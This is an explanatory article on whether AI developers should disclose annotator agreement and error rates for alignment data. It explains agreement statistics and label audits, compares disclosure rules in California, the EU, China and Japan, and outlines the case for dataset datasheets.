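# Should AI developers disclose annotator agreement and error rates for alignment data?

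## Alignment data, annotator agreement and error rates

AI developers first train a chatbot's underlying model to predict text, using an enormous body of writing. The resulting model can continue a document, but it does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Developers then fine-tune it on alignment data, a much smaller collection of judgements about how it should behave. These judgements take the form of sample answers, choices between competing answers, and labels of safe or unsafe. People supply many of them and other AI models supply the rest. The term "annotator" covers both.

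Annotators disagree and make mistakes, and developers can measure both. Annotator agreement is how often annotators independently give the same item the same label. The error rate is the share of labels in a re-examined sample that turn out to be wrong. Outsiders seldom see either figure for a commercial model. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on alignment methods, Lambert counts the collection of human preferences among the most opaque parts of the process. He reports that as of 2026 no developer of an open model had released all its human preference data along with the methods behind it.

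People disagree about whether developers should have to report annotator agreement and error rates for alignment data. Some want developers to publish the figures, some would let companies keep them as trade secrets, some think they would mislead readers, and some would have developers give them to regulators and auditors, roughly as clinical researchers report trial data. Each position rests on a view of what the figures measure, which depends on how the data are produced.

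### How developers make the data

Preference data is a collection of comparisons. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) represents each comparison as a prompt, two responses to the prompt, and a label recording which response is better.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, is one of the few large collections of human judgments with a published method. The researchers took prompts that real users had typed into chatbots and generated two responses to each, using two different models from a pool of 17. Three to five annotators independently rated each pair on a six-step scale from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better", or declared neither response valid, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. They could search the web to check facts but could not use AI tools.

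Whether a label is right or wrong depends a lot on the written instructions annotators work from. Under the HelpSteer3 instructions, overall helpfulness comes first, then correctness, then clarity, while length and simplicity of language are used mostly to break ties. In one worked example, the user asks who won the 2024 European football championship. The first response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the second gets the date and city right but names England. Annotators should prefer the first because the user asked about the winner, even though it contains two mistakes and the second only one. Someone who simply counted mistakes would choose the second. The example also illustrates Lambert's point that the chosen response is often not a correct answer, only the better of the two on offer.

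To control quality, Wang and colleagues discarded every pair that any annotator had marked as having no valid response. For each remaining pair, they kept the three judgements closest to one another and averaged them, or dropped the pair if those three were still more than two steps apart. For the predecessor dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that every annotation had at least two human reviews and that annotators who consistently had low agreement with others were removed. Some developers also check annotators by mixing in questions whose answers they already know.

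The labels then shape the model by one of two routes. In the older one, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model, a separate model that gives each response a score. If two responses score $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When a reward model gives two responses equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that an annotator will choose either one. A two-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The chatbot then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the chatbot more likely to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly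 on the pairs of responses, making the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. In the basic form of both methods, a wrong label counts as much as a correct one.

### Other kinds of label, and who gives them

Alignment data includes demonstrations as well as comparisons. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, used both and set a pattern that many developers followed. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first had annotators write good responses to about 13,000 prompts and trained the model to imitate those responses. For another 33,000 prompts, annotators ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and the team split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine gives 36 comparisons, so one badly misplaced response can make up to eight of them wrong.

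Safety labels, by contrast, are usually yes or no. InstructGPT's annotators recorded whether a response contained violent or sexual content, denigrated a protected class or gave harmful advice. Ouyang's team used these labels to evaluate the model, but developers can also use such labels to train one. The team first used a broader label, "potentially harmful", but dropped it because annotators had to speculate too much about how someone might use the text.

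In AI feedback, a model annotates the data. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes Constitutional AI, an early version, as using a model to produce both fine-tuning examples and preference data from a list of human-written principles. The instruction to the annotating model can be short. In an example reproduced in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the model receives the whole of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of principles for its Claude models, followed by a prompt and several candidate responses. It must explain in two or three sentences which response is best by those principles and give that response's number on the last line. Developers also have models or people grade responses against rubrics, which are lists of separate criteria. *JudgmentBench* (2026) calls rubrics and preferences the two dominant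 forms of supervision where a program cannot check the answer. Labels need no judgement when a program can check the answer, as with a sum or an instruction to start every sentence with the letter g.

The human annotators are mostly contractors. OpenAI hired about 40 for InstructGPT through the freelance site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI, and chose them by a screening test. For HelpSteer3, Scale AI and a second vendor, Translated, recruited and managed more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Those who worked on scientific questions needed a relevant degree, and those who worked on code needed experience as software engineers. Anthropic engages workers through "data work platforms" for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, according to a passage of its Claude Opus 4.8 system card reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' policy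 clauses. Lambert says that a smallish vendor contract costs around half a million dollars and runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and that the buyer can expect to throw away much of the early material. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from the same course, he points out that the buyer and vendor settle the instructions between them, and that people outside the laboratory normally never see the document.

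Ordinary users sometimes act as annotators too, as when ChatGPT shows them two responses side by side and prompts them to pick the better one. Cai and Li note that users know best what they wanted from their own question, but that nobody pays them to be careful and a company cannot insert test questions into conversations that users start. Lambert reports that the mixture of human and AI labels behind the newest models is unknown outside the companies.

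### Measuring agreement

Suppose two annotators independently judge the same 100 pairs of responses. Both choose response A on 40 pairs and both choose B on 33. The first annotator chooses A and the second chooses B on 14 pairs, and the reverse happens on the other 13.

| | Second chooses A | Second chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chooses A | 40 | 14 | 54 |
| First chooses B | 13 | 33 | 46 |
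| Total | 53 | 47 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of pairs on which the annotators agree, here (40 + 33)/100, or 73%. That is realistic, since InstructGPT's annotators agreed 72.6% of the time.

Raw percent agreement can overstate how reliable annotators are, because some matches happen by chance. Two people choosing at random between two labels would agree about half the time. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), the standard survey of agreement measures, gives two reasons why raw percentages do not compare well across studies. The first is that chance agreement depends on the number of labels, falling to a third when people choose at random among three. The second is that it depends on how often each label is used. If two annotators labeled responses at random, marking 95% safe and 5% unsafe, they would both say "safe" on about 90.25%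 of responses and both say "unsafe" on another 0.25%, for 90.5% agreement without reading any of them. Safety labels often have a similar imbalance, because unsafe responses are rare in ordinary traffic.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the part that chance would produce. With $A_o$ for observed agreement and $A_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

The numerator is the agreement the annotators achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, the first annotator chooses A 54% of the time and the second 53%, so by chance they would both choose A on 0.54 × 0.53 = 28.6% of pairs and both choose B on 0.46 × 0.47 = 21.6%. Chance agreement is therefore about 50%, and kappa is (0.73 − 0.502)/(1 − 0.502), or about 0.46, which means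 the annotators achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa has problems when one label is much more common than the other.

Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, even though on a six-step scale "much better" against "much worse" is a far larger disagreement than "slightly better" against "better". Weighted versions of kappa penalise larger gaps more heavily, and Wang and colleagues report one of these. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can also account for degrees of disagreement, and it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. This suits alignment data, where hundreds of people each see a different slice.

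All of these measures need at least two labels on the same item, and developers often collect only one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) explains that the team on an early OpenAI summarization project usually collected a single label per comparison to cover as many comparisons as possible. A developer in that position can compute agreement only on the items that two or more annotators labeled, and has to assume those items resemble the rest.

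### Measuring error

Checkers decide whether a label is wrong by comparing it with a reference label, which they treat as correct. Usually an expert sets the reference label, or several people do after discussing the case. In a label audit, people who did not produce the original labels re-examine a sample of them. The error rate is the share of labels in the sample that differ from the reference labels.

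Suppose a developer draws 400 labels at random and auditors find 20 wrong. The error rate is 5%, but another 400 labels would have given a slightly different count. This uncertainty is usually expressed as a 95% interval, which here runs from about 3.3% to 7.6% (by Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions). A smaller sample widens the interval. If 5 of 100 labels are wrong, the error rate is still 5%, but the interval runs from 2.2% to 11.2%, too wide for a reader to tell a fairly clean dataset from a fairly dirty one. The calculation also assumes that the labels are drawn independently. Thirty-six comparisons taken from one ranking are not independent, so an auditor of data like InstructGPT's should sample whole rankings.

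The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for faults in the reference labels, which can be serious. For the summaries, the reference label was whichever summary the researchers preferred, and they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Whether a label is correct also depends on the instructions given to annotators. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. When a user requested something harmful, a label that was correct under the first instructions could be an error under the second.

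The idea of a wrong label barely applies to some data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset for which 3,603 annotators in five countries followed their own opinions instead of an outside rubric. These annotators can click the wrong button or stop paying attention, but no expert can overrule a sincere answer.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyzes how well a company can detect a careless annotator by comparing a limited number of the annotator's labels with an expert's. If most pairs of responses are nearly even in quality, diligent and careless annotators produce statistically similar labels, so the company must check many more labels to tell them apart with confidence.

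### From one figure to the other

Agreement is cheap to measure, since it needs no expert, and it is tempting to read an error rate off it. Under strong assumptions one can. Let each annotator be wrong on any given pair with probability $e$, independently of the other. On a two-way choice they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A_o = (1 - e)^2 + e^2$$

Setting $A_o$ to 0.73 gives $e \approx 0.16$, so each annotator is wrong about 16% of the time. In most of the 27% of cases where two annotators disagree, one is wrong and the other is right. The equation has a second solution, 84%, for annotators who are usually wrong, and the agreement figure alone does not rule it out. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) gives the same relation in another notation. Two independent annotators disagree on a given pair with probability $(1 - \mu^2)/2$, where $\mu$ is the average label when one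 response counts as +1 and the other as −1.

The 16% figure also assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that 46 of the 100 pairs are obvious and the other 54 each have a right answer but are so difficult that annotators choose at random. The annotators will again disagree on about 27 pairs, but each will now be wrong on about 27. If errors are independent and annotators do no worse than chance on any pair, the true error rate behind 73% agreement is between 16% and 27%. If a developer used the second annotator's choices as the reference labels, an audit would show a 27% error rate even where the first annotator's true rate was 16%, because the second annotator's mistakes would be counted against the first.

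Asking annotators the same question twice helps separate stable differences between them from noise. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* shows that the stable part is the rate at which different annotators disagree minus the rate at which an annotator's first and second answers differ. If two people differ on 27% of pairs, and each reverses their own earlier answer on 10%, then 17 points reflect settled differences of view or habit. If each reverses on nearly 27%, the disagreement is almost all noise.

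The summaries project offers a rough test of whether errors are independent. Where three annotators had judged the same pair, taking the majority raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If errors were independent, equally likely on every pair, and as common among researchers as among annotators, agreement would have risen to about 78%. The two figures are close, which is some reason to think that mistakes peculiar to one person behave like independent noise. The result is not evidence about mistakes that everybody makes, including the researchers, because those raise all the agreement figures together.

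Annotators who share a mistake can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation* (Artstein, 2012) distinguishes reliability, which is consistency, from validity, which is correctness. It compares a mercury thermometer accurate to a tenth of a degree with an infrared one that varies by four tenths. The mercury thermometer is more reliable, but if its scale were printed two degrees too high, its readings would still be consistent and would all be wrong.

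Annotators who share a bias can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the common faults of preference data that longer answers look more helpful. Suppose two annotators always choose the longer response in 100 pairs, and the longer response is worse in 30 of them. They agree on all 100 pairs, but both are wrong on 30. Their kappa is 1, provided the longer response is sometimes A and sometimes B. Lambert adds that annotators are also swayed by flattery and by the opening words of a response. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that the inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was systematic and leaned in a particular direction, unlike independent noise.

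Selecting annotators for their agreement with researchers can build in a shared bias. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's researchers screened candidate annotators for InstructGPT partly by how often they agreed with the researchers' own labels, and counted agreement below 75% against them. A second group, hired without the screening test, agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened group did (77% against 73%), although one would expect annotators chosen for agreeing with the same few people to agree more with each other.

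Agreement is harder to interpret when the annotators are AI models. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed nearly 80% of the time, while model annotators agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. The models may have applied the instructions more consistently, but they may also share biases, because models learn from overlapping text and sometimes from each other's output. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4, as an annotator, has a known tendency to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to respond like it. Distinguishing consistency from shared bias requires reference labels from outside the group of annotators, not just an agreement rate.

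### What disclosure could mean

A demand that developers disclose agreement and error rates leaves much unspecified, including which measure of agreement to report and when to calculate it. Percent agreement, kappa and alpha can give quite different impressions of the same labels, and so can measuring before or after the data is filtered. The weighted kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3 was calculated after the team had removed outlying judgements and heavily contested pairs, so agreement among the raw labels must have been lower. An error rate means little without the sample size, the sampling method and the source of the reference labels.

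Annotator agreement has a clear meaning for comparisons and yes/no safety labels, but not for demonstrations, because two people who each write a good answer will never write the same one. For demonstrations, a developer could at most report how reviewers graded the answers. For AI feedback, agreement with human experts is more informative than agreement among models. Some material that shapes a model's behavior has no labels, so a rule about annotator agreement would not cover it. For example, Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that it improved Claude's alignment by training on model-written documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably.

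Disclosure also varies by recipient. A company might publish its figures, file them with a regulator, show them to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, or give them only to customers who ask. A person can consistently favour one of these options and oppose another, and much of the argument over trade secrets is about which one to choose.

Finally, reporting can be voluntary or required by law. OpenAI's researchers published their agreement rate for InstructGPT, and NVIDIA's published theirs for HelpSteer3, though no law required it. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is a form required by European Union law, with set fields for details such as the provider's address and the date the model reached the EU market. A company that reports voluntarily chooses the figure, the dataset and the timing, and can stop whenever the results are embarrassing.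 Lawmakers who want to require the same report have to make those choices in advance, for datasets they have not seen.

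## What the law now requires developers to disclose

No rule in California, the European Union, China or Japan requires a developer to publish how often its annotators agreed or how many of its labels were wrong. The closest rule is a Chinese national standard, under which a company should discard a batch of safety labels if more than 5% fail a check. The company keeps the result on file. The other rules call for descriptions of the data, some for the public and some for officials.

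To compare the rules, this section uses an imaginary company that fine-tuned a chatbot on 300,000 comparisons bought from a vendor. In 10,000 of them, the user asked for something dangerous. When two annotators judged the same pair, they agreed 73% of the time. Auditors checked 400 labels and found 48 wrong, an error rate of 12%. The company offers the chatbot to the public in all four places.

### California

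Since 1 January 2026, California's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), known as AB 2013, has required anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians, free or paid, to post documentation about its training data on their own website. The law covers systems released since 1 January 2022. It exempts systems used only for security and integrity, systems used only to operate aircraft, and defence systems available only to the federal government.

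Alignment data falls within the law because the Legislature defined training to include testing, validating and fine-tuning. A developer must also post documentation before releasing a substantial modification, which can include fine-tuning that materially changes how the system works or performs. A new round of alignment training can therefore require a new posting. The same applies when one company fine-tunes another company's model, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026).

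California's *Civil Code section 3111* now lists twelve categories that the developer's documentation must cover. The right-hand column shows what the imaginary company might post about its comparisons.

| Category | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | A data vendor |
| 2. How the datasets further the system's purpose | They train the chatbot to answer helpfully and safely |
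| 3. Number of data points, in ranges if the developer likes | 100,000 to 1 million |
| 4. Types of data points (for labelled data, the types of labels) | Choices between two responses |
| 5. Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent | Yes |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Bought |
| 7. Whether it includes personal information | Some prompts may |
| 8. Whether it includes aggregate consumer information | No |
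| 9. Whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified it, and why | Yes, to improve quality |
| 10. When the data was collected | January to June 2026 |
| 11. When the developer first used it | July 2026 |
| 12. Whether development used synthetic data generation | Yes |

The developer has answered every category without disclosing the 73% or the 12%. Category 4 is the only one that mentions labels, and it covers only their type. Category 9 is closer to quality, but it only requires the developer to state whether it cleaned the data and for what purpose. A company that dropped pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed, as NVIDIA's team did for HelpSteer3, could write that it "removed low-quality comparisons". Readers would learn that it had filtered the labels, but not how many it removed or how much annotators had agreed before the filtering.

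Category 12 seems to cover only some AI feedback. The Legislature defined synthetic data generation as using seed data to create artificial data that shares some of the seed data's statistical characteristics. A model that writes new responses from example prompts plausibly does that, but one that only picks the better of two existing responses produces a label, which does not look much like artificial data in this sense. Category 4 covers the type of label, not who gave it, so a company could arguably replace its human annotators with a model without changing its entry for that category.

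The law requires a "high-level summary" that covers the twelve categories, but the Legislature did not define the phrase. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, adds that as of January the Attorney General had issued no guidance on how much detail would satisfy it. Documentation must include the twelve categories but is "not limited to" them, which in principle leaves room to demand more. However, nothing in the text suggests that quality figures are required, and a company that left them out would have a strong defence.

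AB 2013 has no enforcement clause. Sokhansanj expects the Attorney General to act, if at all, through California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets public prosecutors treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice and seek up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs can use that law only if they lost money or property, and a thin data summary seems unlikely to cost a chatbot user either. In October 2026 Morrison Foerster still described enforcement through the Unfair Competition Law as potential. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has sued to block AB 2013, arguing that it forces developers to disclose trade secrets, while another California AI law, SB 53, lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

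### The European Union: models behind chatbots

The EU's AI Act applies to providers that put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based (scope provision reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do a wide range of tasks. The Act requires their providers to describe the training data in a public summary and in technical documentation, which they keep and give to officials on request.

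The provider must write the public summary on a template from the European Commission. The template covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment. It has fields for the kinds of content used and their approximate size. It divides sources into public datasets, private datasets obtained from others, material crawled from the web, user data, synthetic data and other sources. The provider also describes how it respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content.

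Much of the required disclosure helps people find out whether a developer used their work, and that purpose determines how detailed it is. A large provider must list the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. The template requires no comparable detail about annotators. A developer that got annotated data from a vendor would disclose that it had obtained a private dataset, but the template has no field for agreement or error rates.

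The technical documentation must be more detailed. Under Annex XI of the Act, it must include at least the type and origin of the data, how the provider obtained and selected it, the number of data points, and curation methods such as cleaning and filtering. The provider must also describe any measures for detecting unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the documentation must describe adaptations to the model, including alignment and fine-tuning.

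The Commission's Code of Practice mentions annotation by name, although Annex XI does not. Providers can voluntarily use the code to show that they comply with the Act, and it includes a standard documentation form. On that form, a provider describes how it obtained and selected its data, including the methods and resources it used for annotation. The imaginary company might explain that a vendor's staff compared pairs of responses under written instructions and that reviewers checked a sample. The form does not require the company to report the results of those checks.

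The Act lets the Commission request any additional information it needs to assess whether a provider complies, which could include an annotator agreement rate or audit report. Officials must protect trade secrets in this material. The public would normally see none of it, although the code encourages providers to consider publishing some of their documentation. Businesses that build products on the model receive a separate, shorter set of information, which covers the type and origin of the data and how the provider curated it.

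Providers of free and open-source models do not have to produce the technical documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaking them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

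### The European Union: high-risk systems

The Act's strictest rules on labels apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires providers to apply suitable data governance to their training, validation and testing data, including to "annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation". The data must be relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. It must also be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible".

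Article 10 requires data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible", so a 12% error rate is not automatically a breach. A provider could argue that further checking would not have removed many more errors, or that the remaining ones do not matter for the system's purpose. The article sets no maximum error rate and no method for measuring one. A summary at the top of the Commission's page omits the qualification, but it states that such summaries are not legally binding.

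Preference labels fit this wording badly. Even the researchers who set the reference labels for OpenAI's summarization project often disagreed with one another, so nobody could have certified those labels as free of errors. Article 10's requirement that providers examine their assumptions about what the data is supposed to measure and represent suits preference data better. For the imaginary company, that would mean asking whether a choice between two responses records which one was more helpful or just which one was longer. The separate duty to look for bias covers only biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, so it usually wouldn't cover a preference for long answers.

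It is unclear how far Article 10 applies to a chatbot's alignment data. A chatbot is not high-risk merely because it is general-purpose. If a recruitment firm builds a CV-screening tool on top of one, the tool is high-risk, but the firm has probably never seen the preference data used to train the underlying model. The firm can check the data it used for its own fine-tuning and testing. It depends on the model's provider for information about the rest, and the provider's duty to inform businesses that build on its model does not cover error rates.

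Annex IV requires the provider's technical documentation for high-risk systems to include, where relevant, datasheets, which are structured descriptions of how the training data was made and what it contains. They cover the data's origin, the labelling procedures and the cleaning methods, such as outlier detection. A provider can describe its labelling procedures in full without reporting how well the annotators did the work. Authorities can demand the documentation, but providers do not have to publish the datasheets. An independent assessor examines the documentation for some systems before sale, but providers of most stand-alone systems assess themselves.

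These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect six days earlier and postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. For systems built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope (2026), a leasing industry trade association. The Omnibus also simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized enterprises and somewhat larger "small mid-caps" (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

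In the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, legislators blame delays in setting up national authorities and in writing the technical standards that providers would use to comply. Any numerical definition of "free of errors" will probably come from those standards.

### China: the interim measures

China regulates the labelling work itself. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. Under Article 8, when data is labelled during development, the provider must write clear, specific and workable labelling rules, assess the quality of the labelling, and spot-check the labels for accuracy.

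The imaginary company's audit of 400 labels is optional in California but would therefore be required in China. Article 8 does not set a sample size, a measure of agreement or a pass mark, and it does not require the provider to publish the results.

Article 19, in a translation hosted by the legal database CYRILLA, requires providers to explain the source, scale, type and labelling rules of their training data to inspecting authorities, and to supply necessary technical and data support. It does not mention the results of quality checks, but an inspector could reasonably request them as part of that support. Inspectors must keep any trade secrets they learn confidential.

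### China: the annotation standard

The details are in a Chinese national standard, GB/T 45674-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) issued the standard, *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), with China's standards agency. It applies to whoever organises the annotation, which can be a vendor. Developers that buy labels can use it to decide whether to accept a delivery, and outside assessors can use it to evaluate the work.

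SAMR divides annotation into functional data, which trains a model to perform tasks, and safety data, which makes its responses safer. The rules for functional data are looser. Someone must manually spot-check each batch and send inaccurate items back for relabelling. A batch is void if the check finds illegal or harmful content, but no level of ordinary inaccuracy voids it. In SAMR's example of a functional comparison, a user who is going to Beijing asks for an introduction to the city. The preferred response describes Beijing, and the rejected one suggests going to Nanjing instead. An annotator who chose the Nanjing response would have made an error that needs correcting, but there is no numerical limit on such errors. These rules cover 290,000 of the imaginary company's 300,000 comparisons.

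For safety data, at least one reviewer must approve each item, and the organiser must void the batch if more than 5% of the items fail the safety check. An item fails if the response the model is meant to learn from contains risky content or does not deal safely and reasonably with the risk in the prompt. For example, when a user wants to download pirated software, the preferred response should refuse and suggest legal alternatives. A comparison that marks a list of download links as the better response would fail.

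SAMR measures failures against the total volume of safety data, which creates a problem when a company checks only a sample. Suppose the imaginary company treats its 10,000 safety labels as one batch, checks 400 and finds 48 failures. That is 12% of the labels it checked but only 0.48% of the batch, so the batch would pass if the 5% limit were read literally. A company that checked fewer than 5% of its labels could never exceed the limit, even if every label it checked was wrong. The wording makes sense if the count comes from the review that every safety item must undergo. If it comes from a random sample, which the standard also accepts, the sensible reading is 5% of the sample.

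That reading leaves the sample size open, since SAMR does not set one for labels. Suppose 8% of the labels in a large batch are faulty and the limit is 5%. The batch will pass a random check of 100 labels about 18% of the time, but a check of 400 less than 2% of the time. Two companies with equally bad data could therefore get different results under the same limit because one checked fewer labels.

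The criteria for these checks are also partly political. SAMR takes its list of risks from a companion standard on generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025. The English translation, SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), lists 31 risks, including discrimination and breaches of privacy, but also inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image. A label that an American auditor would call correct could count as an error in China, so the two countries' error rates would not be comparable even if both were public.

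The organiser should also have at least 200 safety items for each risk, or 6,200 if it covers all 31, and safety items should make up at least 3% of the labelled data. The imaginary company just meets the second quota, with 3.3%. The earlier draft, SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), proposed that safety items make up at least 30% of the annotation for fine-tuning, which would have required 90,000 of the company's comparisons to be safety items.

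### What Chinese companies record and who sees it

Under SAMR's annotation standard, an arbitrator decides when annotators disagree about an item, and the organiser must keep a record of the decision. When someone corrects a label, the organiser must record the old and new versions, who made each and when. It must also keep reviewable records of each check, including the problems found.

An official with access to these files could approximate both the annotator agreement rate and the error rate. The correction records give the number of labels that reviewers found to be wrong. The arbitration records give the number of disagreements, but calculating an agreement rate would also require the number of items that two or more people labelled. SAMR does not require anyone to calculate these rates or to have more than one annotator judge each item.

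Assessors mainly check that the procedures exist. Under the companion standard, they look for records of spot checks on functional data and of a manual review of every safety item. They also check at least ten sets of task records to confirm that different people did the labelling and the reviewing. The outcome is either "compliant" or "non-compliant", so two companies with failure rates of 1% and 4% would get the same result.

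The companion standard sets minimum percentages for how much training data must be free of illegal or harmful content. Assessors must manually check at least 4,000 items for each medium, such as text or images, and at least 96% must pass. With automated tools, at least 98% must pass. These percentages don't measure label accuracy, so a harmless comparison with the wrong response marked as better would pass. But they show that a regulator can specify a sample size along with a threshold. If 4% of a random sample of 4,000 fails, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is only about 3.4% to 4.7%.

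Neither Chinese standard requires companies to publish figures on their labels. The transparency rules in SAMR's companion standard cover topics such as who a service is suitable for, its limitations, a summary of its models and algorithms, and the personal information it collects.

Both standards are formally recommendations. Tech Jacks Solutions' online guide to Chinese AI rules lists only a separate standard, on marking AI-generated content, as mandatory. Still, a company that needs to register its services has good reason to follow the companion standard, because SAMR states that it supports the process by which providers file and register their services with the authorities.

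### Japan

Japan's government adopted a code on generative AI and intellectual property on 25 August 2026, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data*. The Cabinet Office's provisional English text is titled *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*. The code is not legally binding. Companies that accept it either follow each principle or explain why they do not, an approach borrowed from corporate governance.

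The first principle calls on companies to publish an outline of their models and training data on their websites. The outline covers training methods, the types of data, datasets from others, web crawlers, and whether the company used synthetic data and why. It does not cover labels, annotators or measures of data quality. The imaginary company might state that it trained its chatbot on human preferences and bought the data from a vendor. The vendor would normally have nothing to publish, because the code generally excludes firms that only do part of the development work for someone else.

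A second principle lets people who are in a legal dispute over their creative works, or preparing for one, ask a company whether its training data includes particular web addresses. Such requests do not help someone who wants to know about the quality of labels.

Companies can easily leave detail out of even the outline. They do not have to disclose trade secrets or information related to safety and security, and they could try to claim either exemption for their annotation records. The Cabinet Office publishes a list of the companies that have submitted declarations, with links to their websites, but does not review what they submit. It also advises people not to criticise a company immediately just because it has left some items out.

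### The rules compared

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Legal status | What it requires about labels | Who sees the answer | Agreement or error figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: AB 2013 | Binding since 1 January 2026 | Types of labels; whether the developer cleaned the data, and why | The public | None |
| EU: public summary for general-purpose models | Binding for new models since 2 August 2025 | Sources of data, including data for alignment; nothing specific to label quality | The public | None |
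| EU: technical documentation for general-purpose models | Binding for new models since 2 August 2025; the Code of Practice is voluntary | Curation methods; under the code, annotation methods and resources | EU and national authorities, on request | None, though the Commission can request more information |
| EU: Article 10 and Annex IV, for high-risk systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 (stand-alone systems) or 2 August 2028 (in products) | Labelling procedures; data as free of errors as possible | Authorities and, for some systems, independent assessors | None |
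| China: 2023 interim measures | Binding since August 2023 | Labelling rules, quality assessment and spot checks | Authorities, during inspections | Accuracy checks required, but no set measure or threshold |
| China: GB/T 45674-2025 | Recommended since 1 November 2025 | Review, arbitration and correction, with records of each | The organiser of the annotation, its customers and assessors | Safety batch void if more than 5% fail; no agreement figure |
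| Japan: August 2026 code | Voluntary; follow or explain | Nothing specific; an outline of training data and methods | The public | None |

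## The case for publishing the figures

Every electronic component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset used in AI should have one too, since faults in data can spread through a whole system. The case for publishing annotator agreement and error rates extends this idea to alignment data.

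### What the templates ask about labels

Gebru and colleagues wrote a long list of questions for dataset creators, including "Are there any errors, sources of noise, or redundancies in the dataset?" They also asked who collected the data and what they were paid, whether anyone validated it, how the creators labelled and cleaned it, and whether they kept the raw version. They worded the questions to discourage yes/no answers, but never asked how often annotators agreed. The imaginary company from the previous section could answer the question about errors with "some labels reflect difficult judgements", without giving a number.

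Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, focus on the people who produce the data. A data statement gives the annotators' age, gender, ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training, because a person's "social address" affects how they perceive what they label. One of their examples is a collection of tweets labelled for hate speech. They could describe its 16 expert annotators in detail, including that 12 had Danish as their only native language, but they knew only the countries of residence of the 1,065 crowdworkers who labelled the same collection.

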